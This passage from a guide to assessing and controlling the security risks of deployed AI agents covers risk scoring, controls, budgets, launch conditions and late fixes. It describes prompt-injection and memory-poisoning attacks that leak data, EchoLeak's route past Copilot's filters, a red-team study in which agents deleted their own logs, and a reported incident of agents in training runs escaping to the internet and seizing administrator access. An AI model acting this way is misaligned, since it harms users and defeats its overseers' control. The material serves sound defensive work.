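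Krisper also objects to multiplying grades. Grades such as Low and High have an order but no defined distance between them, so a product like 3 × 2 = 6 has no fixed meaning. In MATRA, therefore, a drop from 9 to 3 does not show that the developer removed two thirds of the risk. If High meant a 50% chance per year and Low meant 1%, the controls would have removed 98% of it.

The booking platform's scores also lose detail in the way Cox describes. Eight scenarios have the same impact grade, so each can only score 3, 6 or 9. Risks with the same score can have very different expected losses. For example, a hypothetical risk with a 40% chance per year of costing €20,000 has an expected annual loss of €8,000, while another with a 15% chance per year of costing €500,000 has an expected annual loss of €75,000. If the planner grades the first High × Moderate and the second Moderate × High, both score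 6.

Defenders of matrices mostly argue from how people use them. Talbot (2018), who writes for risk practitioners, says that the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. He agrees with much of what the critics found, but says that they study poorly defined matrices without the inputs that real users bring. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them as a quick way to show senior managers the main risks without overwhelming them with lesser ones.

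There is also an argument for using a coarse scale. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* notes that more levels give finer resolution but can make the final estimate less reliable when data are limited. This applies to AI agents, because few organisations have any incident history for them. A scale that separates a 10% risk from a 15% risk doesn't help an expert who can't tell them apart.

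Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's worry on Canadian data about twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, the condition Cox had warned about. The matrix still ranked the real infections in roughly the right order, although risks in its low category differed by a factor of 1,000. Clear reversals in the ranking appeared only when the researchers added artificial data points based on the pattern in the real ones. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

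This is only partly reassuring. The researchers chose the severity values by judgement and used them in both the matrix and the calculation they compared it with, so the two were likely to agree. The real data also contained no high risks, probably because blood services had already dealt with them, which an organisation about to launch an agent hasn't had the chance to do.

Krisper wants planners to replace grades with numerical ranges. A planner might estimate that a leak has a 2% to 20% chance per year and would cost between €50,000 and €500,000. A program draws values from those ranges thousands of times and plots how likely the losses are to exceed any given amount. This avoids the errors of multiplying grades and makes the uncertainty visible. But the ranges still come from the same experts, so the method can't make up for missing data.

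A sensible compromise is to use the matrix to separate the serious risks from the rest, and to estimate ranges only where the order would change a decision. The grades also need definitions. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, cites a study in which people evaluated risk matrices in vastly different ways, and recommends unambiguous and preferably quantitative definitions of each output level. On the booking platform, the developer could define High impact as a loss of more than three months' revenue, so that everyone grades impact against the same threshold.

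### Scoring attack paths with CVSS

Security teams already use a standard system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to score the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) use it to score whole attack paths. They study a healthcare assistant that answers patients and clinicians and can access health records. They build a tree of attack paths for each of three outcomes: interference with treatment, a leak of records, and loss of access to records.

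The method needs a data flow diagram and a classified list of threats drawn from public catalogues and ordinary IT security. For each step in a tree, the planner must find a comparable flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and copy its published ratings. If a new kind of attack has no match, the planner uses the ratings of a similar flaw and records why. The planner must also rate the impact of each outcome.

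CVSS calculates how easy a flaw is to exploit by multiplying four factors:

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The four factors stand for how close the attacker has to get (attack vector), how complicated the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a legitimate user has to do something. For a simple attack over the internet that needs no account and no help from a user, the standard values give the maximum score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

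To carry out a prompt injection against the healthcare assistant, an attacker first needs a way to get text to the model. A hijacked user account scores 2.84, a compromised user's computer 3.89, a malicious legitimate user 2.84, a stolen key 2.07 and an intercepted connection 2.22. The attacker needs only one of these, so Nagaraja and Bahsi take the highest score, 3.89. The injection itself also scores 3.89. Both steps have to succeed, so Nagaraja and Bahsi take the lower of the two scores, which is still 3.89. The impact adds 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, and the total rounds up to 7.5.

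This is the same rule of highest and lowest values that MATRA uses, so it also ignores the combined chance of several routes. It separates risks even less well, since 13 of the 15 branches in the three trees score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they chose attacks reachable over a network and gave every outcome the same high impact value. They advise readers to compare sets of controls by how much they change the scores, which is a better use of the numbers than ranking untreated risks.

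On the booking platform, both methods would put the customer leak and the heavy query at or near the top. They would differ on other risks:

- The accidental cancellation scores 6 in MATRA. It has no attacker, so the CVSS formula has nothing to measure and the risk would drop off the list.
- Corrupted agent memory has only Moderate business impact in MATRA. If the planner gave it the high integrity value that the healthcare study uses, CVSS would place it level with the customer leak.
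- An attack that requires expert skill falls in MATRA if the likely attackers are amateurs. CVSS rates the difficulty of the attack but not the people who might try it.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's scoring can give an attack path a lower score when a planner lists more ways to attack the system. They rate the complexity of an attack's second step by the difficulty of most routes to the first. Suppose the only route is easy and the path scores 7.5. If the planner adds two difficult routes to the tree, most routes are now difficult, so the second step's score drops to 2.22 and the path's to 5.9, even though the attacker can still use the easy route.

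Logs and alerts don't change the score, because they don't make it harder for an attack to succeed. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that such measures reduce risk in other ways. A team that spent money only on measures that lower the score would neglect them.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA and Lakera, argues more broadly that CVSS suits security flaws in an AI product but is no longer sufficient for the harm an agent can do to users. Its reason is that a small flaw in one component can grow into serious harm elsewhere in the system. Scoring whole paths partly addresses this, because it rates the impact of the final outcome, but it doesn't help with harm that involves no flaw or attacker.

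A clear advantage of CVSS is that its ratings come from public records that another team can check. But a published rating describes a flaw in somebody else's software, and it measures how easy that flaw is to exploit rather than how often anyone will try. MATRA is the better choice for a first ranking of an agent deployment because it includes accidents and business harm. CVSS is useful afterwards, particularly to a team that already uses it to decide which software to patch first.

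### Common mistakes

Starting from the assets keeps risks separate when they need different controls. Many planners start from a published list of threats because it is quick, but on the booking platform this would hide most of the differences between risks. The attacker aims to control the agent in every hostile scenario there, so a list would have one entry for prompt injection, while the developer faces leaked records, an outage and fraudulent messages to customers, each of which needs its own controls. The planner can still consult the list when looking for attack routes.

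Another mistake is to leave out accidents because they don't seem to be a security matter. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to plan a user's day efficiently and cancels a doctor's appointment and family events. Van hamme and colleagues argue that when a system acts by itself, accidents should be assessed as carefully as attacks, because the system can make errors on a scale that used to require an attacker.

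Accidents are also easier to measure than attacks. The developer can let the agent write 300 typical commands against a copy of the database and count the wrong ones. If none are wrong, the true error rate is probably below 1%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. An agent that makes 1,000 changes a year could still get up to ten of them wrong.

Planners also go wrong when they assess only the model. Suppose tests show that a model resists 98% of injection attempts. If attempts succeed independently, a customer who sends 50 hostile emails has a 64% chance that at least one works. The effect of a successful injection depends on the model's tools and permissions. Dehghantanha recommends tracing the whole chain, for example from an attacker's web page to the text the agent retrieves, the command the model writes, and the file the command changes. At each step, the planner can ask what would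 stop the attack.

Some attackers, including the insiders and suppliers of malicious components that Dehghantanha lists, don't need to manipulate the model. For example, the booking platform's email plugin comes from the OpenClaw community, and anyone who took over its development could add code that copies every support email. None of the four sources of harm in the MATRA case study covers this, although Van hamme and colleagues chose them from a list that includes suppliers.

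## Choosing controls and setting the conditions for launch

A ranked list of risks becomes a design once the planner decides what to do about each risk near the top. There are six options, and most plans combine several. For the customer leak on the booking platform, the developer could:

- Remove the feature. If the assistant stops reading support email, strangers can no longer write to it, but the developer loses the main reason for having it.
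- Limit what the agent can reach. Ordinary software outside the model restricts which records it can read, which commands it can run and whom it can write to.
- Filter. A program, often another AI model, looks for hidden instructions in incoming text or for customer data in outgoing text.
- Monitor. Logs and alerts rarely stop the first leak, but they can shorten it.
- Insure. A policy may pay for lawyers and compensation if it covers the actions of an AI agent. It won't get the customers' data back.
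- Accept. The risk owner records the risk and launches anyway.

Removal is worth considering first because it can be partial. The assistant doesn't need a web browser to answer support email, so the developer could do web research with a separate agent that has no access to the database.

### Limiting reach before filtering

The main reason to put access limits first is that they still work when a filter misses an attack and the attacker fools the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program. Ordinary software called a reference monitor checks every action the agent requests against a written policy and permits or refuses it. The user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can widen it.

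This approach also covers accidents, because the monitor blocks a forbidden deletion whether an attacker or a mistake caused it. Staff can read and check the rules. If they tighten a rule, everything it already prohibited stays prohibited, whereas retraining a filter to catch a new attack doesn't guarantee that it will still catch old ones.

The evidence includes eleven real attacks on agents. In one, a malicious document or website planted an instruction in the long-term memory of the ChatGPT app for macOS. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker, hidden in the address of an invisible image. By the paper's count, excessive access contributed to at least six of the eleven attacks, while all eleven involved information going somewhere it should not have gone. Limiting access alone would therefore have failed to stop some of them.

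The remedy for the rest is information flow control, in which software labels data by origin and restricts where each label may go. On the booking platform, one customer's records could go only into a reply to that customer. But a language model mixes everything it reads, so any output could contain data from any input, and the software has to give each output the labels of all the inputs. Before long every text carries every label and the agent can't send anything. A practical solution is to start a fresh session for each customer, so that no other customer's data can be mixed in.

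Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested how well such limits work in practice. They attacked four open-source agents:

- OpenClaw, the agent on the booking platform
- IronClaw, a rewrite that puts security first
- Nanobot, which keeps its code small
- NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a protective container

The researchers tried 16 attacks, some through chat messages and others through a malicious skill, an add-on for the agent. They reset the machine to the same saved state before each test and used a monitor in the operating system to see what the agent actually did. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. Grouped by type, and leaving out attacks that didn't apply to a particular agent, the successes were:

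| Type of attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusing the way the agent runs tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Crossing between users or skills, or altering memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reaching the agent's code, settings or secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Sending messages or fetching web pages | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
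| Tampering with logs or evading audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The third row supports limiting an agent's reach. OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default, and all five attacks on its code, settings and secrets succeeded. The other three agents ran with some form of sandbox and stopped 13 of 15 attacks. NemoClaw is the most useful comparison because it runs OpenClaw inside a container, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the container.

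However, the container did not separate users from one another, because they all shared the agent inside it. All four agents revealed one user's secret to another user and sent messages to people who had not contacted them. On the booking platform, these would be the customer leak and the fraudulent messages, so besides a sandbox, the developer would need limits on which records the agent can access and whom it can message.

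The choice of model also mattered. Most of the tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When Pirch and colleagues switched to GPT-5.5, successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from 16 to 5, but those on IronClaw fell only from 7 to 6. They conclude that the choice of model hardly affects a substantial share of the attacks, which is truer of IronClaw than of OpenClaw. They didn't rewrite their attacks on OpenClaw for the new model, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more than five times. A better model clearly helps, but an agent with few other protections depends on it almost entirely.

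Access limits also take engineering time, and they can stop the agent from doing useful work, as the read-only database account did. More seriously, a capable agent may get around them. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents in internal training and evaluation runs communicated with each other and reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, without any outside attacker directing them.

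*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to incomplete limits, because the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. The explanation is plausible but would fit almost any escape, so it gives little assurance about the next one. It does suggest a useful precaution, which is to list every shared service the agent can reach and check what each one can do. The Telegram app's automatic image fetching is a smaller gap of the same kind.

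Filters are still useful. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe strong controls on input as a partial mitigation for many common risks. Filters can stop crude attacks sent to thousands of addresses, and a blocked message can alert staff to an attempted attack. They can also help prevent harm that access limits don't. The booking assistant has to write to customers, so limiting its recipients won't stop it from promising a customer a refund that the platform doesn't offer, but a check on outgoing replies might. Attackers have repeatedly got past filters by adapting to them, so a plan should not rely on a filter to prevent the worst outcome.

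### Comparing sets of controls

Most organisations can't afford every control, so they need a way to compare combinations. Nagaraja and Bahsi do this for their healthcare assistant. They give each control a cost level from 1 (a minor configuration change by one engineer) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme), which reflects engineering, infrastructure, daily operation and inconvenience to users. They then change the CVSS ratings of the attack steps that a control makes harder, and recalculate how easy the whole attack path is to exploit.

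For prompt injection aimed at interfering with treatment, the results are:

| Set of controls | Exploitability | Final score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Tie user sessions to known devices | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five ways of getting text to the model | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean and delimit the text, and add rules against overriding instructions | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
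| Harden all five ways, and require human approval for high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

To apply a cost limit, a planner discards any set containing a control above the limit and chooses the remaining set with the lowest score. With a limit of 3, the planner hardens all five ways in. Raising the limit to 4 allows human approval, but this doesn't improve the score because the method counts only the harder of two steps. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a way to avoid paying twice for the same reduction, though they would still consider approval as a last safeguard for dangerous actions.

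Each cost level describes a single control, and the levels can't be added up. Five controls at levels 2 and 3 might cost far more than one at level 4, so an organisation with a fixed budget has to convert the levels into money or staff days.

The ratings for text handling also look generous. Cleaning, delimiters and rules against overrides are each rated as making the attack highly complex. By these ratings, delimiters alone, at cost level 1, would achieve as much as all three together. The research on role labels described earlier suggests that delimiters should be rated much lower.

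Nagaraja and Bahsi also hold the impact of each attack constant, so their method undervalues some of the most reliable controls. For example, restricting the assistant to one patient's records would make a leak much smaller, but the comparison would not count that benefit.

The best set of controls for the hospital wouldn't suit the booking platform either. Hospital users log in, so stronger authentication makes the model harder to reach. But anybody can email the booking assistant, and hardening the other ways in wouldn't make that any harder. A closer parallel is the healthcare study's second attack path, where an attacker interferes with the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks. On that path, controls on what the system does while running, such as a list of permitted tasks, are enough to lower exploitability to 1.62.

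### A budget with invented figures

Estimates in money allow a more direct comparison. All the figures in this example are invented. A company's assistant has a 20% chance per year of leaking customer data, which would cost €1.5 million, so the expected loss is €300,000 a year. The company considers access limits first and then a detector for hostile messages:

| | Chance per year | Expected loss | Cost of the added control | Saving from it | Net benefit |
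|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 20% | €300,000 | – | – | – |
| Access limits | 8% | €120,000 | €40,000 | €180,000 | €140,000 |
| Access limits and detector | 7% | €105,000 | €60,000 | €15,000 | −€45,000 |

The company should buy the access limits and, on these figures, refuse the detector. The detector removes one eighth of the remaining risk, so it saves less once the access limits are in place. On an unprotected system, it would cut the chance from 20% to 17.5% and save €37,500, which is still less than its price. A seller who calculates the benefit that way will quote more than twice what the company would save.

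Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, so the company should test whether its decision survives different ones. Suppose the experts give these ranges:

- The chance of a leak without controls is between 5% and 35% a year.
- Access limits remove between 30% and 90% of the risk.
- The detector removes between nothing and 25% of whatever risk remains.

Each range is centred on the original estimate. If every value within a range is equally likely and the three values are independent, the average savings remain €180,000 and €15,000. Access limits repay their cost in about 98% of the possible combinations, and the detector in about 1%. The decision is therefore robust even though the starting chance varies sevenfold.

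A break-even figure is often easier to discuss. The access limits pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of a leak by 2.7 percentage points, since €40,000 is 2.7% of €1.5 million. The detector has to cut it by 4 points, which is half of the 8% chance that remains after the access limits.

A different assumption about harm could reverse the decision. Suppose the detector's alerts help staff stop a leak early and halve its cost to €750,000. The expected loss with both controls would then be 7% of €750,000, or €52,500. The detector would save €67,500, just enough to cover its price. Before buying it for this reason, the company should check whether ordinary logging with a few alerts would do the same for less.

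Expected loss is also a poor guide when the loss would ruin the company. A large firm can treat an 8% annual chance of losing €1.5 million as a cost of €120,000 a year, but a small firm may not survive the loss. The small firm might sensibly pay €150,000 to insure against it, or leave out the feature that creates the risk.

### The 37% rule

Managers sometimes ask for a ceiling on security spending. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the best-known answer. For the two families of cases it covers, the best amount to spend on protecting a set of information never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without that spending.

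The rule is easy to derive for one of the two families. Let $D$ be the expected loss before any further spending and $z$ the amount spent. Suppose every extra euro removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, at a rate $k$. The total cost is what the company spends plus what it still expects to lose:

$$z + D e^{-kz}$$

This is lowest when the last euro spent saves exactly one euro, which gives

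$$\frac{z^*}{D} = \frac{\ln(kD)}{kD}$$

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/e when $kD = e$. The company needs to spend only a little if spending is much more effective than that, and spending isn't worthwhile if it is much less effective.

In the example above, the rule sets a maximum budget of 37% of €300,000, or about €110,000. A budget below that can still be a bad one. The access limits and the detector together cost €100,000, so the company could buy both and stay within the rule while wasting €45,000 a year on the detector.

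The rule also depends on several assumptions. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes the original model as static, with constant threat, vulnerability and loss. An agent that gains new tools every few months doesn't fit this well. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that the rule assumes the organisation has already found the best measures available at each price. That is a demanding assumption for AI agents, because choosing the measures is most of the work. The model also counts only the organisation's own loss, so it leaves out harm to customers that the organisation never has to pay for.

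The rule does hold for many cases beyond the original two families. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved that it applies whenever the chance of a breach is log-convex in spending, meaning that each extra euro removes the same or a smaller share of the remaining risk than the euro before it.

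Some controls don't meet this condition. Suppose the expected loss is €100,000, and each euro spent on a control reduces that loss by the same amount, until €90,000 has eliminated it. Each euro then prevents €1.11 of expected loss, so the company should spend the full €90,000, or 90% of the expected loss. A project to disconnect an agent from a set of databases one by one might work like this, because some risk remains until the last database is disconnected.

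Shostack + Friends' *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) highlighted a paper by Jan Willemson that challenged the 37% figure. Willemson showed that relaxing one of Gordon and Loeb's conditions can justify spending up to 100% of the expected loss. The rule is therefore useful mainly as a warning that a budget well above 37% of the expected loss should come with an explanation of why the usual diminishing returns don't apply.

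Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm shouldn't automatically spend most on its most vulnerable information. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) explains that, in one of their families of cases, this is because protection becomes extremely expensive as the chance of a successful attack approaches certainty. Similarly, with prompt injection, making the model resist every hostile email could use up any budget, while a list of approved recipients is cheap.

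### Conditions for launch

The risk owner should write down the pass marks before anyone runs a test. Otherwise, if the assistant fails four out of 200 attacks a few days before launch, the team will be tempted to treat four failures as acceptable.

Access limits and model behaviour need different pass marks. A limit that ordinary software enforces should hold every time, so one failure should stop the launch. Testers can check it by sending the forbidden requests themselves from the agent's account, without tricking the model. On the booking platform, they would try to read another customer's booking and to email an unlisted address. The model's behaviour varies, so its pass mark has to be a rate. For example, the developer might allow three wrong answers in 300 routine enquiries, provided none concerns money.

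The organisation also needs a way to turn the agent off, and should rehearse using it. Since the model is untrusted, the off switch should cancel the agent's login details and cut its connections instead of instructing it to stop. A rehearsal can show whether the person on duty on a Sunday knows how to use the switch, what happens to half-finished tasks, and who answers customers in the meantime. ASD's ACSC and its partners also want agents to stop and refer the matter to a person whenever a situation is uncertain.

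Rollback means returning the model, the prompts, the tools and the agent's memory to an earlier version that worked. In the ChatGPT attack described above, reinstalling the app would not have helped if the planted memory had survived. A backup can restore deleted bookings, but nothing can recall an email that the agent has sent. If outgoing messages could cause serious harm, this is a good reason to delay them or require approval before they are sent.

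After an incident, an investigator must be able to work out which text led to which action. The logs therefore need to include:

- the incoming message and any documents the agent retrieved
- the versions of the model and prompts
- each tool call, with its details, the account it used and the result
- every permission granted or refused, and who approved what
- changes to the agent's memory

The agent must not be able to edit these records. Pirch and colleagues got three of the four agents to delete the contents of their session logs by asking in a chat. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it. They also warn that agent logs can become huge and repetitive. Before launch, the team can stage a small incident and ask someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct it from the logs alone.

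Finally, a named person accepts the residual risk in writing. The statement should be specific enough to make the signer uncomfortable. In the invented example, it would say that the company estimates an 8% chance per year of a €1.5 million leak and has decided against a detector. The signer's bonus shouldn't depend on the launch date.

### Staged rollout

Launching in stages limits the harm from anything the tests missed. The agencies give no thresholds for moving between stages, so each organisation has to set its own. The booking platform might use these stages, with invented numbers:

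1. The assistant drafts replies and the developer sends them. It moves on after 300 drafts with no more than three errors and no disclosure of another customer's data.
2. It answers routine questions by itself, and can read only the bookings of the customer who wrote. It moves on after 1,000 replies with the same proportion of errors and still no disclosure.
3. It can move a booking to another date. The database holds each change for an hour so that the customer or developer can reverse it.
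4. It can prepare cancellations and refunds, but a person approves every one.

The developer should also decide in advance what would send the assistant back to the previous stage. One disclosure to the wrong person would be enough, as would an error rate above the pass mark. A sudden rise in blocked actions should at least pause the rollout, because it may mean someone is looking for a way in. Controls needed only at a later stage can wait until then.

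Human approval becomes less reliable the more often people have to give it. Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, and two of the eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* involved some human weakness. Reviewers do better with a few important decisions than with many trivial ones. The approval screen should show who will receive a message and which records it contains. The developer can also occasionally insert a draft with a deliberate error to check whether the reviewer is still reading.

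### Changes that reopen the assessment

An approval applies to the system that the team tested. Four kinds of change should reopen the assessment:

- **A new model version.** Pirch and colleagues' results for OpenClaw changed from 16 successful attacks to 5 with a different model. A change in the other direction could open eleven attack routes without anyone altering the agent's own software.
- **A new tool.** The agencies describe a support agent that gains a third-party scheduling component. An attacker compromises the component, uses permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
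- **A new data source.** If the booking assistant starts reading customer reviews, everyone who can post a review can write text that reaches the model.
- **A new user group.** In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs software updates obeys a user outside the privileged IT group who asks it to delete the firewall logs as well. Its permissions were safe only as long as the right people were giving the orders.

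When the deployment changes, the team can update the data flow diagram and rescore only the attack trees that the change affects. It should then rerun the related tests against the existing pass marks, and the risk owner signs again if the residual risk has grown. After a new model version, the team should repeat all the tests of the model's behaviour, because nobody can reliably predict which answers will change. It needs to repeat the tests of access limits only if the update also changed the software or permissions around the model.

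## Building security in from the start or adding it later

An organisation can also launch a system first and secure it afterwards. Security staff call this retrofitting, and government agencies advise against it. NCSC-IE, for instance, wants security to be part of the design rather than added later. How much an organisation loses by waiting depends on the control. It can add a filter in the second year about as easily as in the first week, but if it starts logging late, it can't go back and record what the system did before then.

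### One chatbot, secured early or late

The Irish public chatbot described earlier has one version for citizens and another for caseworkers. Suppose the department had launched it in a hurry. Both versions search the same index (the store of documents from which the chatbot takes its answers) through one account with wide access. Engineers trained the model further on old enquiries that included people's names. Nobody kept logs, and the department accepted the cloud supplier's standard terms. A year later it decides to put all of this right. The estimates of work in this table are judgements, not measurements:

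| Item | Work if the department adds it after a year | Does it undo the exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Hours or days, or longer if other software has come to depend on the wide access | No. It stops further access, but whatever somebody copied stays copied |
| Separate public and internal parts | Weeks, to sort the documents, build a second index and repeat the tests | No. People keep the answers they already received |
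| Documents in the index | A short deletion job, then a search through caches and backups | Only for future answers, and only if every copy goes |
| Data in training | A new training run from a clean copy of the model, then all the tests again | Only in the new model. Copies of the old one still contain the data |
| Logging | Days | No. The missing year stays missing |
| Vendor contract | A negotiation without rival bidders, or a change of supplier | Rarely. The supplier can promise to delete old data, but the department can hardly check |
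| Filters | Days to install, then regular updates | No |
| Monitoring | Days to set up alerts, then staff time | No. It can reveal old leaks only if logs exist |

Filters are the easiest to postpone. The department can add one between the public and the model later without changing the model or the documents, and it would have to keep updating the filter anyway.

Separating public documents from private ones gets harder as the system grows, because somebody has to decide whether the public may see each one. This takes an afternoon or two for 200 documents, but it could take a team weeks for 20,000 if there is no record of who added which.

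Training data are the hardest to fix later. An engineer can delete a row from a database, but a model stores what it learned across millions of numbers, and no one can reliably remove the part that came from one citizen's letter. The department is fairly lucky because it runs an open model, so if it kept the original, it can train again without the names. It couldn't do that if a supplier had trained its own model on the department's prompts.

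Deletion from an index can also be incomplete. PupuWeb, a minor technology site, reports second-hand on a Lasso Security investigation which found that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could still reach cached data from deleted or private code repositories after Microsoft had blocked people from retrieving it. Labels can fail too. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* describes a coding error, identified on 21 January 2026, that let Copilot Chat summarise sent and draft emails labelled confidential. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. A label protects a document only if the software checks the label properly, so it is safer to leave the most sensitive documents out of the index.

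A small leak can become expensive if the department hasn't logged the chatbot's answers. If it learns that the chatbot disclosed somebody's details, it can't tell whether this happened to one person or to thousands, and it may have to warn everyone.

The department should therefore decide before launch what goes into the index, what goes into training, what the logs record, and what the supplier may do with the data. It should also separate the public and internal parts early, because much else depends on that. Tight permissions are easy to add later, but they take so little work at the start that there is seldom a reason to wait.

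### Do late fixes cost 100 times more?

Advocates of early security often claim that fixing a problem late costs up to 100 times more. The figure comes from general software engineering. Barry Boehm reported the effect in 1976 and supported it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* with data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. *An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell, 2001) cites a later estimate by Boehm and Philip Papaccio that mistakes in requirements cost 50 to 200 times as much to fix if they reach the finished product.

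Boehm later became more cautious. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during requirements and design. They added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5 to 1. They also found that good architecture reduces the cost increase even in large critical systems, by confining most fixes to small, separate modules. An AI agent can have the same advantage if all its actions pass through a single checkpoint, because late changes to the rules then need to be made in only one place.

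Another version of the claim has a weaker origin. Roger Pressman writes in his software engineering textbook that an error costing 1 unit to correct during design will cost 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing, and 60 to 100 after release. Many people attribute these ratios to a study by the IBM Systems Sciences Institute. Laurent Bossavit, who investigates the evidence behind such claims, looked for the study and reported in the research note *Rubric* that Pressman cites course notes from 1981, and that the institute was a training programme, not a research body. Any project data behind the ratios would date from 1981 at the latest and could be as old as 1967.

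Bossavit's criticism means that nobody can check the ratios, though it doesn't prove them wrong. They still circulate, and the software newsletter Computer Things found the same IBM chart in many articles on the cost of bugs. Synopsys, which sells security testing, cited the institute when arguing that companies should fix security issues early.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation they found back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. One NASA paper listed nine sources as studies of what errors cost. Of these, only Boehm's book used real project data, and four were fictitious examples. Menzies and colleagues also found other reports based on real projects, some with steep increases and some without, but they often couldn't get the underlying figures.

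They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, run by 45 organisations in six countries. Developers recorded when they introduced each defect, when they removed it and how long they worked on it. The median time to fix a mistake in the requirements was:

- 13 minutes if they caught it when reviewing the requirements
- 10 minutes in unit testing, which checks one piece of code at a time
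- 33 minutes in integration testing, when the pieces first run together
- 24 minutes in testing of the whole system

Fix times varied so much that these differences were not statistically significant. The only significant increase in the whole analysis was for mistakes made during planning, which took 8 minutes to fix in the requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing.

The study's data stop before delivery, which is an important gap because the famous ratio is about fixes after delivery. Menzies and colleagues answer that the older reports already showed 40-fold to 100-fold increases before delivery, and that their own data show no such increase. That is a fair reply to the older reports, but the study still did not measure the cost of repairing a live system. It also ignored how serious each defect was. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a method designed to remove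 mistakes early, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it. The researchers accept that bad early decisions about a system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to change.

For security, developers' time is often the smaller part of the cost. Correcting a permission might take 15 minutes before launch and 15 minutes a year later, but in between an attacker can use it. If a control costs $c$ a year and lowers the yearly chance of a loss $L$ from $p_0$ to $p_1$, then putting it off for $t$ years costs

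$$t\,\big[(p_0 - p_1)L - c\big]$$

In the earlier budget example, access limits reduce expected loss by $(p_0 - p_1)L$, or €180,000 a year, and cost $c$, or €40,000 a year. Waiting six months saves the company €20,000 but adds €90,000 of expected loss, for a net cost of €70,000. This holds even if the work is no more expensive later, so a planner can argue for early access limits without the 100-fold figure.

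None of these cost studies covers an AI deployment, and there is little data on defensive work even for ordinary software. For *Time Spent on Hardening* (2025), a blogger asked a dozen software researchers whether anyone had measured how much time developers spend on hardening their programs, and they knew of no such study. The ratio for AI could be lower than for older software, because an operator can change a prompt or a list of permitted actions in minutes. It could also be higher, because a change to the model means repeating the tests of its behaviour, and some training data can't be removed. An organisation that needs a figure for its budget should estimate the work for its own system.

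### EchoLeak, a flaw repaired after launch

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs, and it can read the emails and files that the employee using it can read. In January 2025 researchers at the start-up Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider make Copilot leak this material by sending the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow instructions hidden in the email. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

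*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three protections that Microsoft had in place and the attack got past: a classifier for hidden instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which the app could load content. The list failed because an approved Microsoft service could fetch content from outside addresses. The shared package service in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident left the same kind of gap.

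Aim co-founder Adir Gruss said the repair took five months, which he considered very long for such a flaw (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Part of the delay, he said, came from finding the right teams and explaining a new kind of vulnerability to them. Microsoft made the final changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that customers reportedly gained options to stop it using outside messages in some situations.

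Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no exploitation. Adding security later therefore worked in this case, but with some luck, because the people known to have found the flaw chose to report it.

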